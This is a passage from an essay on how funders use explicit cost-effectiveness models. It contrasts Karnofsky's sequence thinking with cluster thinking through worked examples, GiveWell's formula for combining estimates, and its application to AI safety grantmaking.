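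Models can also show that a disagreement doesn't matter. In the lead example, two people whose estimates of the scanner's chances differ by a factor of three could still agree to fund it. Models can also be used to rule options out, as GiveWell does with charities that seem unlikely to be two or three times as cost-effective as cash transfers. This is harder in AI safety, where reasonable inputs differ by factors of a hundred. It works best when comparing projects that share most of their uncertain inputs, because those inputs cancel out.

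### Cluster thinking

Karnofsky responded to the problem of guessed inputs by limiting how much any one model can count. He called the usual approach "sequence thinking", which means linking a series of best guesses and accepting whatever follows from them. His alternative, "cluster thinking", means considering a decision from several separate perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and giving less weight to the less reliable ones.

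He compared a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker might halve the estimate for vaccination twice, once for weak evidence and once for doubts about the organization. The same person might cut the estimate for space research by 95%, 75%, 80% and another 95%. These cuts leave a quarter of the vaccination estimate and 1/8,000 of the space research estimate. Space research still has the higher estimate if it started more than 2,000 times as high, which can easily happen when the estimate counts everyone who might ever live in space.

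A cluster thinker would count the calculation as weak evidence for space research because it is so uncertain. They would choose vaccination because it has the better organization, expert support and the stronger record behind it.

Karnofsky mainly argued that a long chain of guesses fails if a single link is badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson's case for having one's body frozen after death depended on ten propositions, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. If one that he put at 50% should have been 1 in 100,000, the combined probability is 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky also pointed to successful forecasters, who combine several models and get suspicious when one differs wildly from the rest.

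GiveWell published a more formal version alongside the essay. It combines the points of view with much the same formula as his skeptical prior, giving less weight to the less certain ones. Suppose a calculation puts a charity at 1,000x but could easily be off by 1,000, while general experience with charities suggests 1x, give or take 1. The combined estimate is about 1x. If further research confirmed the 1,000x and reduced its uncertainty to 10, the combined estimate would rise to about 11x. So to persuade a cluster thinker, one has to make an argument more reliable rather than make its conclusion larger.

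The simple formula assumes that the points of view are independent. This is doubtful for AI safety, because the experts a funder consults often work with the people who built the model. Their agreement with the model is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and Zhang's worry about selection applies to expert opinion as much as to spreadsheets.

The usual objection is that cluster thinking hides the reasoning. A funder can grant that any argument has no visible flaw and still give it little weight, which Karnofsky said was a typical reply of his. He admitted that he found it very hard to explain which outside considerations he was using and how he weighed them. In his view, reasoning that is easy to follow is not necessarily right, and he recommended sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for the final choice. That is reasonable advice for one person, but when a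 foundation makes the final choice this way, the applicant gets a letter like the one the Center for AI Policy received.

Karnofsky changed his earlier ranking of what to fund because of explicit arguments, though not because of any single estimate. He wrote in 2014 that he had at first dismissed other people's views on the worst global catastrophic risks as naive logic, but came to take them seriously after learning how much work had gone into them. He later funded work on these risks as head of Open Philanthropy.

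Cluster thinking also makes it harder to test whether a model guides decisions. If a calculation is only one of five considerations, changing its result won't change most grants, even when the funder takes it seriously. The effect should appear in close decisions. A funder that recorded its estimate before each decision, and kept the estimates for grants it refused, could count how often the estimate changed the outcome.
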